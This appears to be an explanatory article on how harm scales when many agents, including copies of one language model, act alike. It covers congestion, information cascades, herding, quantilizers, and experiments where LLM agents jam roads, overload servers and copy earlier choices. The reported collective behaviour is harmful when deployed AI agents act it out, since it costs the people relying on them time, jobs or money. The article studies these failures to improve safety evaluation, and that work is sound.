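# Systemic effects when many agents follow the same humanlike strategy

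## Why the cost of one action may not predict the cost of many

Some actions do little or no harm when one person takes them but a great deal when thousands take them at once. One saver can empty an account without troubling anyone, but if most of a bank's savers do it in the same week, the bank can fail. Economists, moral philosophers and engineers have all studied such cases, mostly under different names. Four recurring mechanisms are congestion on a shared resource, herding after earlier choices, bank runs, and market crashes amplified by shared selling rules.

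This is now a practical question for artificial intelligence, because AI models learn much of what they do from records of human behaviour, and a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. An agent that acts like a sensible person may well be harmless on its own, but whether a thousand are harmless depends on how the damage grows with the number of agents, which a test of one agent does not show. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, argues that model testing in general has this problem, since the usual evaluation covers a single deployment while safety also depends on how deployed models behave together.

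### One strategy, many agents

Many agents follow the same strategy when a single rule determines what each of them does. The agents may be people, such as the subscribers to one investment newsletter, or copies of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. These models learn from an enormous body of text to write as people would. A model that can also choose and carry out actions is called an LLM agent. Its choices are humanlike because it learned from human writing, and agents that run on the same model have the same habits.

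That a human would take an action is decent evidence that it is safe, because people have usually tried it many times and somebody would have noticed a disaster. But that evidence comes from people acting while others did different things. When one investor sold her shares, other investors were buying or doing nothing, which is partly why her sale was harmless. The human record includes very few days when everybody sold, so it may not show what happens when many agents take the same action at once.

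Language models supply much less of that variety. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 of them to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. Running one model repeatedly does not restore the variety either. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a model rate someone's ability after reading sentences with "only" or "even". The model gave the top rating on every "only" trial, although the experimenters had set its sampling to a level that many researchers expect to produce human-like variation. Its ratings on other trials varied only as noise around one fixed judgment, whereas people's ratings differed because they read the sentences differently.

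In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 50 models through 258 psychology experiments that people had already taken. Each model's repeated answers varied so little that the team had to ask it to describe a spread of answers in words to compare with the spread of people's answers. Asking for human behaviour can make answers even more alike. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered questionnaires, and the variance of their answers fell by about 61% when the prompt told them to answer as a human would. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* that mixing models did little to make answers more varied in teams of interacting agents. However, it is harmless for a thousand agents to name the same tree, and that task is very different from selling shares.

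### Harm as a curve

A *per-action cost* is the expected harm, as a number, that someone assigns to one action. It is *fixed* if it doesn't depend on what others do, like a library fine of 20 pence a day. It is *state-dependent* if it does, as the fine would be if the library charged more whenever other readers were waiting for the book. The *harm curve*, H(n), is the total harm when n agents take the same action. *Marginal harm*, H(n) − H(n−1), is the harm that the nth agent adds.

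Three invented cases show how much the curve's shape can vary. In a park, each visitor who drops a wrapper adds two units of work for the cleaner, so H(n) = 2n. In a small office, each person who takes calls on speakerphone disturbs every other caller, so n callers cause n(n−1) disturbances, which is 0 for one caller, 2 for two and 90 for ten. In a wood, walkers pick wild garlic from a patch that can survive nine pickers a season. A tenth picker kills it, a loss of 100 units, and later pickers add no further loss.

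The table gives the total harm in each case, with the marginal harm of the last agent in brackets.

| Agents acting (n) | Litter | Speakerphones | Wild garlic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 2 | 4 (2) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |
| 5 | 10 (2) | 20 (8) | 0 (0) |
| 9 | 18 (2) | 72 (16) | 0 (0) |
| 10 | 20 (2) | 90 (18) | 100 (100) |
| 20 | 40 (2) | 380 (38) | 100 (0) |

The litter curve is linear, so counting a fixed harm of two per wrapper gives the right total for any number of visitors. The speakerphone curve steepens steadily. The garlic curve is flat up to a threshold, where it jumps, and is then flat again. The speakerphone and garlic cases are both examples of *superadditive harm*, where many actions together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. For example, ten speakerphone callers disturb no one if each is in a separate office.

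The economist Roy Harrod, quoted in *On Causal Consequences* (1974), observed in 1936 that doing certain things n times can have more than n times the effect of doing them once. In his example, a million lies told close together in time and place may destroy far more than a million times the trust that any one of them destroys. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, defines much the same idea for harms that nobody coordinates, including climate change, gentrification and excessive financial risk. Kahn also allows for cases with no sharp threshold. Enough affluent newcomers will price the old tenants out of a district, though no single newcomer does so and no particular number marks the point where it happens. Philosophers dispute whether such cases exist or only have a threshold too fine to see.

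Superadditive harm is easy to confuse with an *externality*, which is harm that an action does to people other than the actor. Litter is an externality, but each piece adds the same amount of harm. In the office, the tenth caller adds 18 disturbances. Nine of them are an externality because they fall on the other callers, and the rest fall on the tenth caller, who has to listen to everyone else.

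### How agents react to one another

So far, n has been fixed. In practice, it depends on what people expect others to do, and the direction of that dependence matters a lot. Actions are *strategic complements* when each becomes more attractive as more others take it. For example, each person who stands up at a concert gives the people behind them more reason to stand. Actions are *strategic substitutes* when each becomes less attractive as more others take it. For example, a guest at a shared supper has less reason to bring pudding when more of the other guests bring one.

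When actions are substitutes, people who can see one another's choices tend to choose differently, so guests at a shared supper bring a mix of dishes. If the guests all follow the same rule and cannot see what the others are bringing, they may all bring trifle. The problem with complements is that seeing others act is a reason to act, so a few people acting can lead a whole crowd to follow.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. For example, when everyone at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down sees only backs. If they had all stayed seated, they would have had the same view and their feet would hurt less, so a stable equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it.

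### A threshold with a thousand agents

Ordinary behaviour can produce real thresholds. London's Millennium Bridge swayed sideways under the crowd on its opening day in 2000. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed observations from almost 30 bridges and argue that walkers who are out of step, and are only trying to keep their balance, on average add a little energy to the sway. They argue that any falling into step is a result of the sway, whereas the popular explanation treats it as the cause.

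In their formula, a bridge has some damping, c₀, which is its capacity to absorb motion. Each walker changes the damping by an average amount σ, which is usually negative, so N walkers leave c₀ + Nσ. Once N passes −c₀/σ, the total drops below zero and the sway grows instead of dying out. If a bridge starts with 100 units of damping and each walker removes one, the sway dies out with 99 people but grows with 101. On the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, sideways acceleration reached at most 0.2 metres per second squared with 73 people and 1.2 with 145, so about twice the crowd produced six times the shaking. Every walker in the formula removes the same amount of damping, but the sway starts to grow only when the crowd passes the threshold.

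A larger version of the garlic patch has 1,000 agents, each of which can take a certain action or not. There is no harm if fewer than 50 act, but if 50 or more act, the harm is 1,000,000 units.

The marginal harm is zero for each of the first 49 agents, 1,000,000 for the fiftieth, and zero for each of the rest. If all 1,000 act, any one of them can truthfully say that staying out would have changed nothing. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls this the problem of collective impact, in which enough people choosing differently would prevent or reduce a serious harm, yet no one person's choice seems to make a difference.

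It also matters whether the agents decide separately. Suppose that human habits give each agent a 1% chance of acting. A thousand people who decide independently will take about ten actions in total, and the chance of reaching 50 is less than one in a billion billion. A thousand copies that all make the same decision will take either no actions or 1,000, so they will pass 50 and cause the disaster 1% of the time. Testing one agent by itself cannot distinguish these cases, because in both the agent acts 1% of the time, as a human would, and does no harm when it acts alone.

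### Quantilizers

One proposal for safer AI, the *q-quantilizer*, relies directly on the costs of single actions. It uses a *base distribution*, a probability distribution over the actions open to an agent, usually weighted by how likely a human would be to take each one, and a utility function, which scores each action. An ordinary maximizer takes the action with the highest score, however strange. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10% of what a human might do, in proportion to how likely a human would be to do it. Jessica Taylor proposed the design while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. *Quantilization*, an entry in the reference pages of the online forum LessWrong, describes it as more a theoretical tool than something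 engineers could readily build.

Quantilizers are attractive because their expected cost has a guaranteed limit. It is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for any fixed cost function that gives each action a cost of zero or more, regardless of what others do. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives the limit as 10 times the base cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The designers do not have to know what the costs are. If the average cost of human behaviour is low, the quantilizer's will be fairly low too, even when its utility function leaves out something people care about. The abstract of Taylor's paper illustrates the danger of such omissions with an AI whose task is to make money on the stock market and which gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

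Crashes are usually caused by many sellers, though, and the same sale can be harmless one day and ruinous another, depending on who else is selling. A fixed cost function has to assign that sale the same cost on both days. In the 1,000-agent example, it has to assign the action the same cost whether three other agents act or three hundred. Can any cost attached to single actions capture this kind of harm?

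## Congestion: when the same choice crowds a shared resource

Congestion is the simplest case in which the result of an action depends on who else takes it. A drive that takes 20 minutes on an empty road can take 100 minutes on a full one, and an estimate that ignores traffic can at best be an average of the two.

### Roads that slow down as they fill

Economists model this with *congestion games*. Each player picks one of several options, such as roads, and each option gets worse as more players pick it, so the players' choices are strategic substitutes. In 1952, John Wardrop described an equilibrium for road traffic in which every road in use takes equally long and no unused road would be quicker. This is a Nash equilibrium because no driver can save time by switching roads. Robert Rosenthal defined the general game in 1973 and proved that it always has an equilibrium in which nobody has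 to choose at random, as *The Coordination Gap* (2026) recounts.

His proof uses a number called the *potential*, which falls whenever a driver makes a switch that saves them time. Suppose a trip on either of two roads takes 10 minutes for each car on that road, with three cars on the first and one on the second. The potential adds up each road's travel times with one car, two cars and so on up to its present number. That is 10 + 20 + 30 for the first road and 10 for the second, or 70. If one driver moves from the first road to the second, their trip falls from 30 minutes to 20, and the potential also falls by 10. The two changes are always equal. Because each such switch lowers the potential, no arrangement of cars can repeat. The number of arrangements is finite, so drivers who switch one at a time must eventually reach an equilibrium, where no driver can save time by switching.

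The proof holds only if the drivers switch one at a time. If all three leave the first road on the same morning, the second road has four cars and takes 40 minutes, which is worse for everyone. Drivers who follow the same rule and see the same information are likely to switch at the same time.

Even when drivers reach an equilibrium, it may be a poor one. In an example from the economist Arthur Pigou, one road to town always takes 1 hour. The other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour when half of them do. The second road is never slower than the first, so every selfish driver takes it and everyone spends an hour.

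The average time is x·x + (1 − x)·1 hours, which reaches its minimum of ¾ of an hour when x is ½. Half the drivers still spend an hour on the road and the other half spend 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off than before. But selfish drivers won't stay at this split, because anyone on the slow road can save time by joining the fast one.

The gap arises because drivers don't account for the delay they cause others. Drivers on the second road spend x² hours in total, so each extra driver adds 2x hours. Half of that is the driver's own trip, and half is an externality, the delay to everyone already there. When x is ¾, a driver who joins the second road has a 45-minute trip but adds 90 minutes to the total, whereas taking the first road would add only 60. In theory, a toll equal to the cost of the delay to others would bring drivers to the best split.

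Pigou's selfish drivers take 4/3 as long as they would at the best split. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) gives 4/3 as the upper limit of this ratio, the *price of anarchy*, when travel times rise linearly with traffic. The ratio can be much higher when travel times rise more steeply. If the second road took x¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers would still average an hour, but the best split would average about 17 minutes.

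Braess's paradox is that adding a road can make everyone slower. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a version with 18 drivers and two routes. Each route has one stretch that costs 10 for every driver on it and another that always costs 210, so when the drivers split evenly, each pays 300. Adding a free link lets drivers combine the two variable-cost stretches and skip the fixed ones. A variable-cost stretch costs at most 180, so using the link is always cheaper. All 18 drivers use it, and each pays 360.

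The El Farol bar problem, which Brian Arthur posed in 1994, has a threshold instead of a smooth curve. A bar in Santa Fe is enjoyable unless too many people come, and everyone has to guess the attendance from past weeks. If they all use the same forecasting rule, the forecast will be wrong, because everyone comes when it predicts a quiet night. When Arthur gave his simulated drinkers a variety of rules, attendance hovered near the threshold with significant fluctuations, according to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026). LLM agents can do about as well if they can talk to one another. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes an experiment by Takata and colleagues in which 20 LLM agents formed social groups and attendance fluctuated slightly above capacity.

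### Fifty drivers and one warning

Pigou's drivers waste time because each one's interest conflicts with the group's. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a game without that conflict. Every morning, N commuters choose between two identical roads, and a road with n cars takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, which is both an equilibrium and the lowest possible average. If they all take the same road, each trip takes 100 minutes.

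The commuters were 50 LLM agents, each a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned off. A random draw assigned the roads on the first day, and the agents chose their own roads on the other 59 days. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on each of the past five days, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

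The team varied only the daily traffic broadcast, with ten runs for each of four conditions. The first had no broadcast, the second gave the previous day's travel times on both roads, and the third gave a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The fourth added one sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the road might become congested. In the table, the times and switching rates are medians over the ten runs, and the last column is a mean.

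| Broadcast | Average travel time | Agents who changed road each day | Agents who chose the previously emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's times | 71 minutes | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 minutes | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 minutes | 7% | 4% |

Fifty drivers who each tossed a coin would average 60.8 minutes, so none of the broadcasts did as well as chance.

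With no broadcast, the agents failed in the way that Rosenthal's proof allows. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other after the second day. All 29 on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road and two on the other. After that, nearly everyone changed roads every morning and the jam moved with them.

The warning produced a lasting jam. About 96% of the agents took the same road day after day, even though the broadcast kept reporting that the other road was nearly empty. In one of the runs, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons may not reflect how the model actually chose, but they fit what happened. Agents avoided the empty road because they expected others to fill it, so it stayed nearly empty. The team continued the ten runs with the warning to day 100, and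 the jam persisted in all of them.

This was not a Nash equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent who switched would be the fourth on the other road and take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. The agents rarely switched, even though their own records listed one slow trip after another.

Ezaki and colleagues' formula for the cost shows what the two bad cases have in common. If a share p of the drivers take one road, the average time is 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes. Let f be the share who choose the road that was emptier the day before. Since f is always either p or 1 − p, it can replace p in the formula, and averaging over many days gives

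average time = 60 + 160 × [(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f].

The squared term measures the loss from consistently favouring or avoiding the emptier road, and the variance measures the loss from a reaction that changes from day to day.

With no broadcast, the lean accounted for 34.1 of the 34.2 minutes above 60. The jam moved every day, but the agents always headed for the emptier road. With the warning, they almost always avoided the emptier road, which added about as much time. Under the bare tip, the average reaction was close to even, so the lean added only 0.4 minutes, while day-to-day variation added about 4. If the agents had chosen by coin toss, variation would have added only 0.8 minutes, so even these agents were moving together to some extent.

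The *common component* is the part of the agents' choices that moves together. It makes sameness harmful in a large group. If each driver tosses their own coin, the average trip takes 60 + 40/N minutes for N drivers, so the excess over 60 minutes is 2 minutes for 20 drivers and 0.04 for 1,000. If 96% of the drivers make the same choice, the excess is about 34 minutes regardless of group size.

Changing the broadcast immediately changed the agents' choices. When the team replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times after day 30, between 96% and 100% of the agents chose the empty road the next morning. This moved the jam to that road, so the average travel time was still 94 to 100 minutes that day, before falling to around 70. When the team made the opposite switch, from travel times to the warning, no agents took the emptier road the next morning.

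### Other models and partial warnings

The warning had a smaller effect on two other models, adding about 3 minutes to travel times for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither settled entirely on one road. These small increases are only weak reassurance, because both models already tended to avoid the recommended road under the bare tip, when their travel times were about 86 and 79 minutes, so they had less room to get worse.

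Reasoning helped one model and seems to have hurt another. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 75 minutes under the warning, compared with 92 without reasoning, and no run got stuck. The newer GPT-6 Luna never got stuck without reasoning, but at its default reasoning setting it got stuck in all ten runs, including five with only the bare tip. Its reasoning may have produced the equivalent of the warning, since in the run that the team checked, 88% of its stated reasons under the bare tip were about other drivers switching or crowding. Thinking one step ahead helps a driver when the others don't, but when they all do it, they end up on the same road again.

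The result also depends on the prompt. One rewording of the warning gave 83 minutes instead of 95, and adding the previous day's travel times gave 86. Every version told the agents to think about how other drivers would react, which may have encouraged the reasoning that trapped them.

Warning a few of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw the previous day's times, the average time was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with 15 and 95 with everyone. Agents who saw the times chose the emptier road about 70% of the time, and warned agents chose it about 4% of the time. These opposite biases offset each other in a mixed group, so a group with 30% warned should split about evenly between the roads.

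### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in groups of 20 for 40 days, with a bonus for short travel times. Six groups saw the previous day's times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the tip and warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Choosing by coin toss would average 62.0 minutes in groups of this size, so people did about as well as chance. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 and 96 minutes.

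The people avoided the agents' mistake because only some of them used the same humanlike strategy, not because they reasoned better. In the warned groups, 119 people answered a questionnaire, and 47 of them said they usually took the other road because they expected people to switch, which is the same reasoning that led to the agents' mistake. Another 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, and the rest ignored the report or said it depended. These habits were fairly stable, so some people consistently followed the tip while others avoided it. By contrast, 98 out of 100 warned agents followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days.

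The comparison is not exact. The people played for money, and their instructions didn't ask them to anticipate others' reactions. The team also ran the human and AI groups at different times.

Another 240 people then played in groups that included 5, 10 or 15 agents among the 20 drivers, all with the tip and warning. The people knew that some drivers were AI, but not how many.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Group average | People's average | Agents' average |
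|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes |

People learned to take the road that the agents avoided. They chose it 65% of the time when the group had five agents and 91% of the time when it had 15. They adapted without knowing the share of AI drivers, which they guessed to be between 63% and 69% on average, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

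With 15 agents, too few people were left to balance the traffic. If all 15 agents take one road, the best the five people can do is take the other. The agents' commute is then 80 minutes and the people's is 40, so the group averages 70. The real groups came close to this. Anyone who sent an agent to drive for them would have had a commute nearly twice as long as those who drove themselves.

Agents can lose out to other AI models in a similar way. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides. Each agent on the smaller side gained a point, and each agent on the larger side lost one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent outscored the others by 0.11 points a round. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six they scored 0.33 points a round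 below the rest. Six of 11 agents are a majority, so they lose whenever they all choose the same side. This was a small pilot with one to three runs per setting, and the single agent's lead could easily be chance.

### How identical agents can spread out

Some LLM commuters reach a balance between routes. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025) gave 40 agents a choice between a road that takes 20 minutes plus 3 per car and another that takes 40 plus 1 per car. On the first day, all 40 chose the road that is faster when empty, and the trip took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on that road and 25 on the other, both roads took 65 minutes, and the agents stayed where they were. This split is a Nash equilibrium, and its average travel time is within a minute of the lowest possible.

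The likeliest explanation for the difference is that Liu and colleagues wrote inertia into the prompts, making agents reluctant to change their habits. After a bad day, some agents moved and others stayed, which is closer to the one-at-a-time switching in Rosenthal's proof. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation on the two roads, but in a related experiment on when to leave for work, removing the inertia made agents overreact to delays and settle down more slowly or not at all. The roads were also unequal, which may have made a difference. The lack of a shared broadcast is a weaker explanation, because Ezaki and colleagues' agents had none either in the runs that averaged 96 minutes.

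The format of an agent's memory also affects crowding. Goodyear and colleagues had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equal roads for 40 rounds. In a typical round, about 40% of the agents were on the emptier road when they saw a summary of earlier rounds, but only about 15% were when they saw the full transcript. An even split would be 50%. Averaged over all the rounds, though, each road carried about nine agents in nearly every version, as it did when people played, so the long-run average can look balanced even when most of the agents are swinging from one road to the other.

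Identical agents with identical information can only spread out by choosing at random, and language models are not good at this. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites two studies of rock-paper-scissors in which LLMs favoured some moves, although the equilibrium strategy is to play each one a third of the time. Using a mixture of models may not solve the problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that greater diversity among the models makes overload more likely when a resource is scarce.

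A small difference in what each agent sees can affect whether agents crowd a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one last chance to submit a job to one of two servers. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. A status report still listed A as down, but every agent saw a correct record showing that it was working again.

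Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their jobs to A and finished about six jobs. This is not an equilibrium, because when every agent goes to A, each has a six in nine chance of success, and any one of them would be certain to succeed by switching to B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9. If every agent had independently chosen A with 74% probability, the group would have finished 7.4 on average. Crowding did no damage in a version with only six jobs left, because A had room for all of them.

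The team then put a number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall, grouped differently. With GPT-6.1 Sol, groups that shared a number finished 5.1 jobs on average, and groups with different numbers finished 7.25. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the averages were 5.5 and 7.25. The numbers made little or no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, whose agents kept choosing A almost every time.

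Sol's agents chose server A 160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 times when they had different numbers. A test of single agents would not show so small a difference. But nine of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs when their agents had different numbers, and none did when the agents shared one.

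## Herding: when agents copy earlier choices and discard what they know

Ezaki and colleagues' commuters did badly because they had to guess what others would do. Agents who can see what others have already done face a different problem. Those choices are evidence, so copying them is often sensible, but someone who copies adds no evidence of their own. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people choosing one after another can all make the same mistake. An *information cascade* begins when everyone makes the same choice regardless of their own information.

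### How a cascade starts

Suppose 1,000 doctors choose, one after another, between two new drugs, A and B. Before any testing, each drug is equally likely to be the better one. Every doctor has run a small private test, which points to the better drug 70% of the time. Doctors can see what earlier doctors prescribed but not their test results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own test.

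The first doctor prescribes the drug that her test favours, and the second doctor prescribes the drug that his test favours. If his test agrees with her choice, he has two reasons to prescribe the same drug, and if it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own test. Anyone who sees both prescriptions can therefore work out both test results.

Suppose the first two doctors chose A and the third doctor's test favours B. Each test multiplies the odds by 7/3 in favour of the drug it favours, so the odds that A is better are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7, or 7 to 3. She should prescribe A. She would also have prescribed A if her test had favoured it, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from her choice. He has the same public evidence she had, so he prescribes A too, as do the remaining 996.

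If the first two doctors choose differently, their tests cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one drug leads by two. In each pair of doctors, both tests are right 49% of the time, both are wrong 9% of the time, and they disagree 42% of the time. Disagreement only delays the cascade, and after ten doctors there is about a 1% chance that it has not begun. The probability that it settles on the worse drug is

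0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%.

That figure stays the same however many doctors follow. If all 1,000 voted at once, each relying only on their own test, the chance of a majority for the worse drug would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Even a majority vote of seven independent doctors would be wrong only 12.6% of the time, less often than the cascade.

### The information that copiers withhold

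Every doctor in the cascade is acting sensibly. By copying instead of following her own test, the third doctor raises her chance of being right from 30% to 70%, which helps her patients. The harm is that later doctors never learn her test result.

The loss can be large. In the ordinary sequence, about 156 of the 1,000 doctors choose the worse drug on average. If the first 21 followed their own tests and everyone else copied the majority of those 21, that average would fall to about 32. The first 21 would make two or three more mistakes in total, but the other 979 would make about 126 fewer.

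The harm from copying also depends on how many agents have yet to choose. By copying, the third doctor withholds a result that could have helped 997 others, whereas the last doctor harms nobody by doing the same thing.

In a cascade, as with strategic complements, the first few choices make the same choice more attractive to the next person, but only by revealing information. Prescribing a drug doesn't make it work better for other doctors' patients, whereas in a bank run each withdrawal also leaves less money for everyone else. Because choices matter only for the information they reveal, cascades are fragile. The thousandth doctor has no more public evidence than the third, so if one doctor in the cascade published a test that favoured B, A's lead would fall to one and the next doctor would go back to following their own test.

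### How readily people copy

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested cascades in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. Students took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Before guessing, each student privately saw one ball, which indicated the correct urn two times out of three. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave later students a reason to copy them.

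*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments of this kind, and the larger dataset suggests that people copy others less than would benefit them. *The Wisdom Of Others*, a blog post about the work, gives the total as 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people. When the data showed that following others would pay better, players mostly chose wrong and earned 53% of the possible payoff, only slightly more than by choosing at random. The average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified it. The third doctor's odds of 7 to 3 are only just above 2 to 1.

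Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, also found that people give their own information too much weight. The size of the error is less certain. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of signals instead of using the accuracy the experimenters had announced, which could make rational players look irrational. If people do give their own signals too much weight, they earn less but help the group, because following a signal reveals it to everyone who chooses later.

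In a market, a moving price can remove the reason to copy. Cipriani and Guarino (2008), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, studied this with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London. The professionals traded one at a time in an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

In the first version, the price always equalled the asset's expected value given the trades so far. After two purchases, it would be about 84. A trader with a bad signal would then value the asset at only 70 and should sell, whereas the third doctor should copy the earlier choices. Each purchase raises the price enough to cancel the benefit of copying, much as a state-dependent cost might.

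In the second version, there was only a 15% chance of any news about the asset. Without news, it was worth 50 and trades were random, so each trade moved the price only slightly. A trader who received a signal knew that there was news. After a run of purchases, the price could therefore be low enough that even a trader with a bad signal would profit from herding. Cipriani and Guarino found that the professionals seldom herded in the first version and herded more often in the second, but less than theory predicts.

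### Language models in the traders' place

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, repeated the experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The prompts included the trading history and each agent's own past decisions and reasons. As in the human experiment, each trader gave one decision for a good signal and one for a bad signal, which shows whether the signal affected the decision. The table gives percentages of all decisions, including the breakdown of human herding that Hansen and Lee added in 2026.

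| Decision | People, price adjusts fully | Models, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts cautiously | Models, price adjusts cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Herd (part of the row above) | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

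The models never herded, even though herding would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions when the price adjusted slowly. Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but the models mostly did it by ignoring earlier trades. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. A trader who took those trades into account would have valued the asset at 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, and bought either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued it at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if nobody had traded, so it would have sold on a bad signal.

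The same mistake explains why models sometimes traded against the market. An agent that never values the asset above 70 will sell at any higher price, even with a good signal. In the first version, all of the models' trades that ignored their signal went against the market in this way. A population of such agents would avoid cascades, but each agent would discard the crowd's information instead of its own.

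The agents also earned less when they avoided herding. When Hansen and Lee told them when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions under the cautious price, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its trading agents for profit therefore has a reason to make them herd. Asking the models to act like typical humans, driven partly by greed and fear, did not have the same effect.

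Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, prove that herding is unavoidable under certain conditions. In their setup, LLM agents act in turn and use Bayes' rule to combine their private observations with a public belief based on earlier actions. After a finite number of turns, they all take the same action regardless of what they observe. Hansen and Lee's trading agents mostly failed to do this updating, so their results don't contradict the theorem. The theorem suggests that agents that made better use of the trading history could be more prone to cascades.

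### Songs with a running count

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a lot of copying in a much larger experiment, reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. The new version had 168,480 agents running on 13 models, with each population using a single model. Each agent received a persona with musical tastes, picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend.

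For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. The team also ran 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents who could see a running count of each song's recommendations, starting at zero. Half of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other half put the most recommended songs first.

Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations, p, with its share among the independent agents, p₀. They measured the gap by summing p × log(p/p₀) over all songs, which gives zero when the shares match. The models' average gap was about nine times the human gap when songs appeared in random order and four times when popular songs came first. The hits also varied more between worlds for models than for people, especially for models that don't reason before answering.

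Early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, a song's share among the first 30 agents predicted its later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Human crowds tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16 worlds, their popularity rankings moved closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the experiment. The models' rankings moved in no consistent direction, although a longer experiment might have shown some correction.

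The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music and downloaded it, whereas the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The models can be compared more directly with each other, and the more capable ones generally copied less. When popular songs came first, GPT-5 diverged from its independent choices about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as much.

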